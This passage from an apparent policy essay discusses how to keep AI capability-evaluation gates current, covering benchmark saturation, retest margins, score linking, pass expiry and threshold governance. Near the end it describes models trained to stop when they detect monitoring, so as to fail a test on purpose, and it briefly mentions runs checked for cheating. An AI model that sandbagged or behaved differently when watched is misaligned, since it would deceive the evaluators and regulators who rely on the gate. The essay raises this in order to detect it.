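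A developer might also move abroad to avoid the gate. If the gate applies to everyone who sells in a country, as the example clause could, moving the head office works only if the company also stops selling there. Belfield suggests that governments could also limit large purchases of advanced chips to developers that accept oversight, since only five to ten companies can afford frontier training and they depend on these scarce chips. But he assumes that progress will continue to require vast computing power. If better methods let a small foreign group train an equally capable model and publish its weights, criminals could download it, and the gate would delay the domestic model while preventing little harm.

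A pass can also mislead people who rely on it. In the example, it rules out only a 20% completion rate on the networks the evaluator used. A customer who reads "approved by the regulator" may think the model is safe, although the gate tested neither biological weapons nor the model's honesty. Laws can encourage this mistake. SB 813 would have let developers use a certificate as a defence in court, giving them a reason to treat it as the end of their responsibility. Under the example gate, the verdict should state the capability, the model version and the limit tested, and passing should not protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that the test did not cover.

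## Keeping thresholds and tests up to date

Even when an evaluator states exactly what they tested, their verdict goes out of date. Three parts of a gate become outdated, each for a different reason.

| What ages | Why | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Models improve until they reach its ceiling | The strongest models all score near 100% | Add harder items and link the new version to the old one |
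| The elicitation method | People find better tools and can afford more computing | An old model scores higher with new tools | Update the method and retest models that passed narrowly |
| The threshold | Attackers and defenders change | Real intrusions become more or less common than the designer assumed | Derive the limit again from current figures |

Suppose last year's best model passed the example gate because it completed the mock network in only 8% of runs, and this year's completes it in 60%. The evaluator can look for the cause by rerunning last year's model with this year's tools. If it still scores about 8%, the models have improved, and the gate correctly stops the new one. If the old model now scores 40%, better tools explain much of the rise, and last year's pass was probably a mistake. Neither result justifies raising the 20% cutoff, which would require evidence about real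 attacks showing that a 20% completion rate has become less dangerous.

### How quickly models outgrow a test

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the strongest models. Epoch had corrected errors in the benchmark in the meantime, so the first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a revised set of 43.

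METR's time horizon tasks stayed useful for a shorter time. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the new version "nearly saturated". In May it updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to note that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take that long.

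AISI's short cyber tasks have the same problem. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. When models have no token limit, their success rates are now so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

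When a model nears the top of a benchmark, its score depends more on how the evaluator analyses the results. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Because some of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, the estimate runs from 8 minutes to an hour, which is too wide a range to show whether Astra is above or below a gate's cutoff of 20 minutes.

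Still, a ceiling does less damage to a gate than to a ranking, because a gate only has to separate models on either side of its cutoff, not the best models from one another. If every new model completes the mock network in 90% of runs, the example gate stops them all, which is correct as long as the 20% cutoff is correct. A test is much less useful if its ceiling lies below the threshold, as Anthropic found when its models passed most of its quick biology tests. A saturated test also can't show how fast models are improving, which the designer needs to know to decide how often to retest.

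Replacing a test takes time too. AISI's Zero Energy range, which two models have already solved, took five months to build. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold over those five months, so the designer has to make the test much harder than anything the models available at the start can solve.

METR replaced its tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. One of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, so for now people will have to write most of the replacement tests.

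### Better tools and different attackers

A fixed elicitation method makes old and new scores comparable, but it understates what models can do, and the gap can grow. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a trend measured at a fixed budget may be too flat. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but lets the prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. A gate therefore needs a fixed set-up for measuring the trend and the best current set-up for the verdict.

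A threshold goes out of date when attackers get new tools elsewhere. AISI compared the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on longer attacks, a lag of four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. If the gate cannot cover the developers of open-weight models, stopping a closed model may delay criminals by only about half a year.

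The example gate's designer assumed 1,000 attempted intrusions a year, a 0.5% success rate without the new model, and a limit of 10 successes a year. If free models raise that success rate to 0.8%, eight attempts a year succeed without the new model, so it can add only two successes instead of five. The tolerable increase in the success rate falls from 2-fold to 1.25-fold. If defenders instead use AI to repair their networks and the rate without the new model falls to 0.2%, the tolerable increase is 5-fold, and the designer could raise the cutoff.

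If the ordinary rate passes 1%, intrusions exceed the limit before any new release. The gate would then have to stop every model that helps an attacker at all, including those that help no more than a model anyone can download for free, although holding those back would prevent little harm. The designer should raise this with whoever chose the limit of 10 instead of quietly adopting a higher baseline.

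### How far abilities move between tests

If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, that length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months and 1.7 in three. A gate meant to stop models that can do 20-hour tasks should therefore act at about 7 hours if tests are six months apart, and at about 12 hours if they are three months apart.

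The example gate measures a completion rate, so its designer needs to convert growth in time horizon into a change in that rate. A simple method assumes that doubling a model's time horizon doubles its odds of completing a given task. A 20% completion rate means odds of 0.25 (one success for every four failures). Dividing by 2.8, the growth in time horizon over six months, gives odds of 0.088, or a rate of about 8%. A model that completes the network in 8% of runs today could then reach 20% in six months.

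The last two columns of the table assume a single test of 100 runs. The harmless model has a true completion rate of 5%, which would rise to only 13% after six months of growth.

| Gap between tests | Growth | Rate the gate must rule out | Most successes that allow release | Chance of stopping the harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 13 | Under 0.1% |
| Three months | 1.7 | 13% | 7 | 13% |
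| Six months | 2.8 | 8% | 3 | 74% |

A long gap therefore causes many false alarms for developers. The margins also combine. If the evaluator's methods reach only half of a model's best performance, the six-month gate has to rule out a measured rate of 4%, and a single success in 100 runs would stop the release.

The full margin suits a gate that tests on a fixed schedule and lets a developer release updates between tests. The example gate tests each new version, so it needs a smaller margin. The four-month doubling compares successive models, whereas a model with unchanged weights improves only through better tools and larger budgets. A model with published weights needs a wider margin because other people can train it further and nobody can recall it.

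The formula also assumes a steady rate of growth. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months moved only between 4.1 and 5.0, so no single model explains the trend. But the trend may be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to 2.1, and growth over six months would rise from 2.8-fold to 7.2-fold. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone, so the designer should ask developers for the scores of unreleased ones.

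Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A gate with a cutoff in the 2-to-30-minute range needs a wider margin, because a model could pass through the whole range very quickly. Above that range, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumes, so this problem matters less for a gate about 20-hour attacks, though few of the tasks are that long.

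Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's chart implies. If the same is true of cyberattacks, the margin is too wide.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures that partly conflict with this. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On the shorter tasks, the odds of success grew 2.9-fold in seven months. Under the conversion above, that is a doubling every 4.6 months, close to the benchmark rate. The March figures also fit the conversion, because the odds halve when task length doubles, but the October figures fit it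 less well. Naam is right that performance on real work lags far behind the benchmarks, but it can still rise quickly from a low level, and the retest margin depends on how quickly it rises.

Testing more often reduces dependence on these assumptions, but it takes staff. METR makes six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all, then checks them for cheating and reruns the faulty ones, which takes at least one to two weeks per model. Retesting ten released models every three months, at a week and a half each, would take 60 weeks of work a year, more than one team could do. By August, METR had not published time horizons for several notable models, including GPT-5.5.

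### A routine for upkeep

The designer should always have at least one harder network finished and unused, because partial progress on the current networks gives too little warning that a model will soon complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed half the steps of AISI's range "The Last Ones" on average, and by April another model had finished the whole attack. A designer who waited for the first result before starting a five-month build would have been about three months late.

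When a new model is tested, the evaluator has to link its scores to the old ones, because revising the tests can change whether a model passes. In version 1.1 of its time horizon tests, METR added long tasks, removed or changed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about 2.3 hours to roughly 3.5 hours. GPT-5 would have passed a gate with a three-hour limit under the old version but failed it under the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89.

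For the example gate, the evaluator would run a few older models on both networks:

| Model | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 9% |
| C | 40% | 22% |

A cutoff of 20% on the old network corresponds to about 9% on the new one, so a designer who kept the 20% figure would let through models that the gate used to stop. But converting the cutoff carries over any mistake in the old one, and it doesn't work if the new network tests a different skill, such as avoiding live defenders. In that case the panel of experts has to choose a new cutoff.

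Keeping some old networks in the new version makes it easier to link scores across versions later, but each reuse increases the risk of a leak. If scores jump on the shared networks but not on the new ones, the evaluator should suspect a leak and retire the shared networks.

A pass also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, and events such as further training or the release of a major new tool should end it sooner. Further training matters because a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as the first. The evaluator can try each new tool on a control model whose ability it already knows. If the control's completion rate rises from 30% to 45%, its odds of completing a run nearly double. With the same increase in odds, a released model that completed 11 of 100 runs, the most that the example clause allows, might now complete about 19%, close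 enough to the cutoff to need a full retest. If the control's score hardly changes, the evaluator can renew the pass without a full retest.

A retest that finds a released model over the limit should have the same consequences as a first test. The developer can add safeguards or restrict access to a model it hosts, but an expiry date on published weights has little practical effect.

A gate also needs a standing procedure for handling errors. Developers, evaluators and outside reviewers should be able to report them, and the evaluator should publish each correction and the verdicts it affects. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full records of every run, including the model version, settings and exact code, so that they can often rescore old runs without repeating them. It also recommends numbering versions so that readers can tell a bug fix from an added item or a change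 of design. For a gate, the evaluator should rescore past runs after a bug fix, link scores across versions after adding an item such as a test network, and reconsider the cutoff after a change of design.

### Who may change the threshold

All twelve developer frameworks that METR compared contain provisions for updating them, so updating is normal. An independent gate needs updates too, but the same body should not make every kind of change. For the example gate, a reasonable division would be:

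| Change | Who decides | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error in the scoring | The evaluator, after a second evaluator has checked it | None |
| Replace a hidden network with a similar one | The designer | None |
| Add a new kind of challenge, such as live defenders | The designer, with a new cutoff from the expert panel | Three months, with a practice network |
| Lower the cutoff | The expert panel, for up to six months; the regulator to make it permanent | One month |
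| Raise the cutoff | The expert panel and the regulator, after public comment | Three months |
| Change the limit of 10 intrusions a year | The elected body that set it | As the law provides |

Raising the cutoff takes more consent than lowering it because wrongly raising it can do more harm. A cutoff that is too low delays some harmless models until the panel corrects it, whereas one that is too high may let a dangerous model be released, and nobody can undo the intrusions that follow. A developer with a finished model also has a strong reason to lobby for a higher cutoff, while the companies that criminals might attack next year have less reason to lobby against it because they don't know they will be targets.

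The objection to this asymmetry is that an evaluator or panel inclined to expect the worst could lower the cutoff several times, and each step would be hard to reverse even after defenders had improved. The six-month expiry is meant to prevent this, because the old cutoff returns unless the panel persuades the regulator to keep the lower one. The regulator should also review the threshold every year using new figures on intrusions, even if nobody asks for a change.

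A change can loosen a gate without altering the cutoff, as the move to a harder network did in the example. The rules should therefore treat any change as a loosening, and require the fuller consent, if it would let a reference model pass that the gate used to stop. The same applies to a new interpretation of the wording. Anthropic and some of METR's staff disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed its AI research threshold, and the interpretation that prevails matters as much as an amendment would. The designer of an independent gate should publish binding interpretations, and no loosening should apply to a model that the evaluator has already begun to test.

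### Giving notice without giving away the test

Developers have a fair claim to advance notice, because a company that learns of a lower cutoff the week before a release cannot build the filters or arrange the vetting that the gate would accept. But if the company knew what a new test contained, it could train its model to fail the test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal to address this conflict by stating an evaluation's aims and methods openly while withholding hazardous or easily contaminated material such as cyber datasets. For the example gate, the designer would announce the new cutoff and the presence of live defenders, but would keep the defenders' exact methods and the network's layout secret.

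Even a general description of the next test can reveal something a developer could exploit. A developer that knows the next network will have live defenders could train its model to stop whenever it detects monitoring, which would lower the model's score on every network of that kind. The evaluator can check for this by also running the model on an older type of network. If the model does well there but stops at the first sign of defenders, while earlier models kept going, the evaluator should fine-tune the model and test it again.

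Giving notice also delays the stricter rule. If abilities double every four months, they grow 1.7-fold during a three-month notice period, and a developer may rush to release a model before the rule begins. The designer can discourage this by applying the new cutoff to every model released after the announcement, with a retest once the notice period ends. A developer could still release a model under the old cutoff in the meantime, but would risk having to withdraw it within months. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the lower cutoff should apply to them from the day of the announcement.
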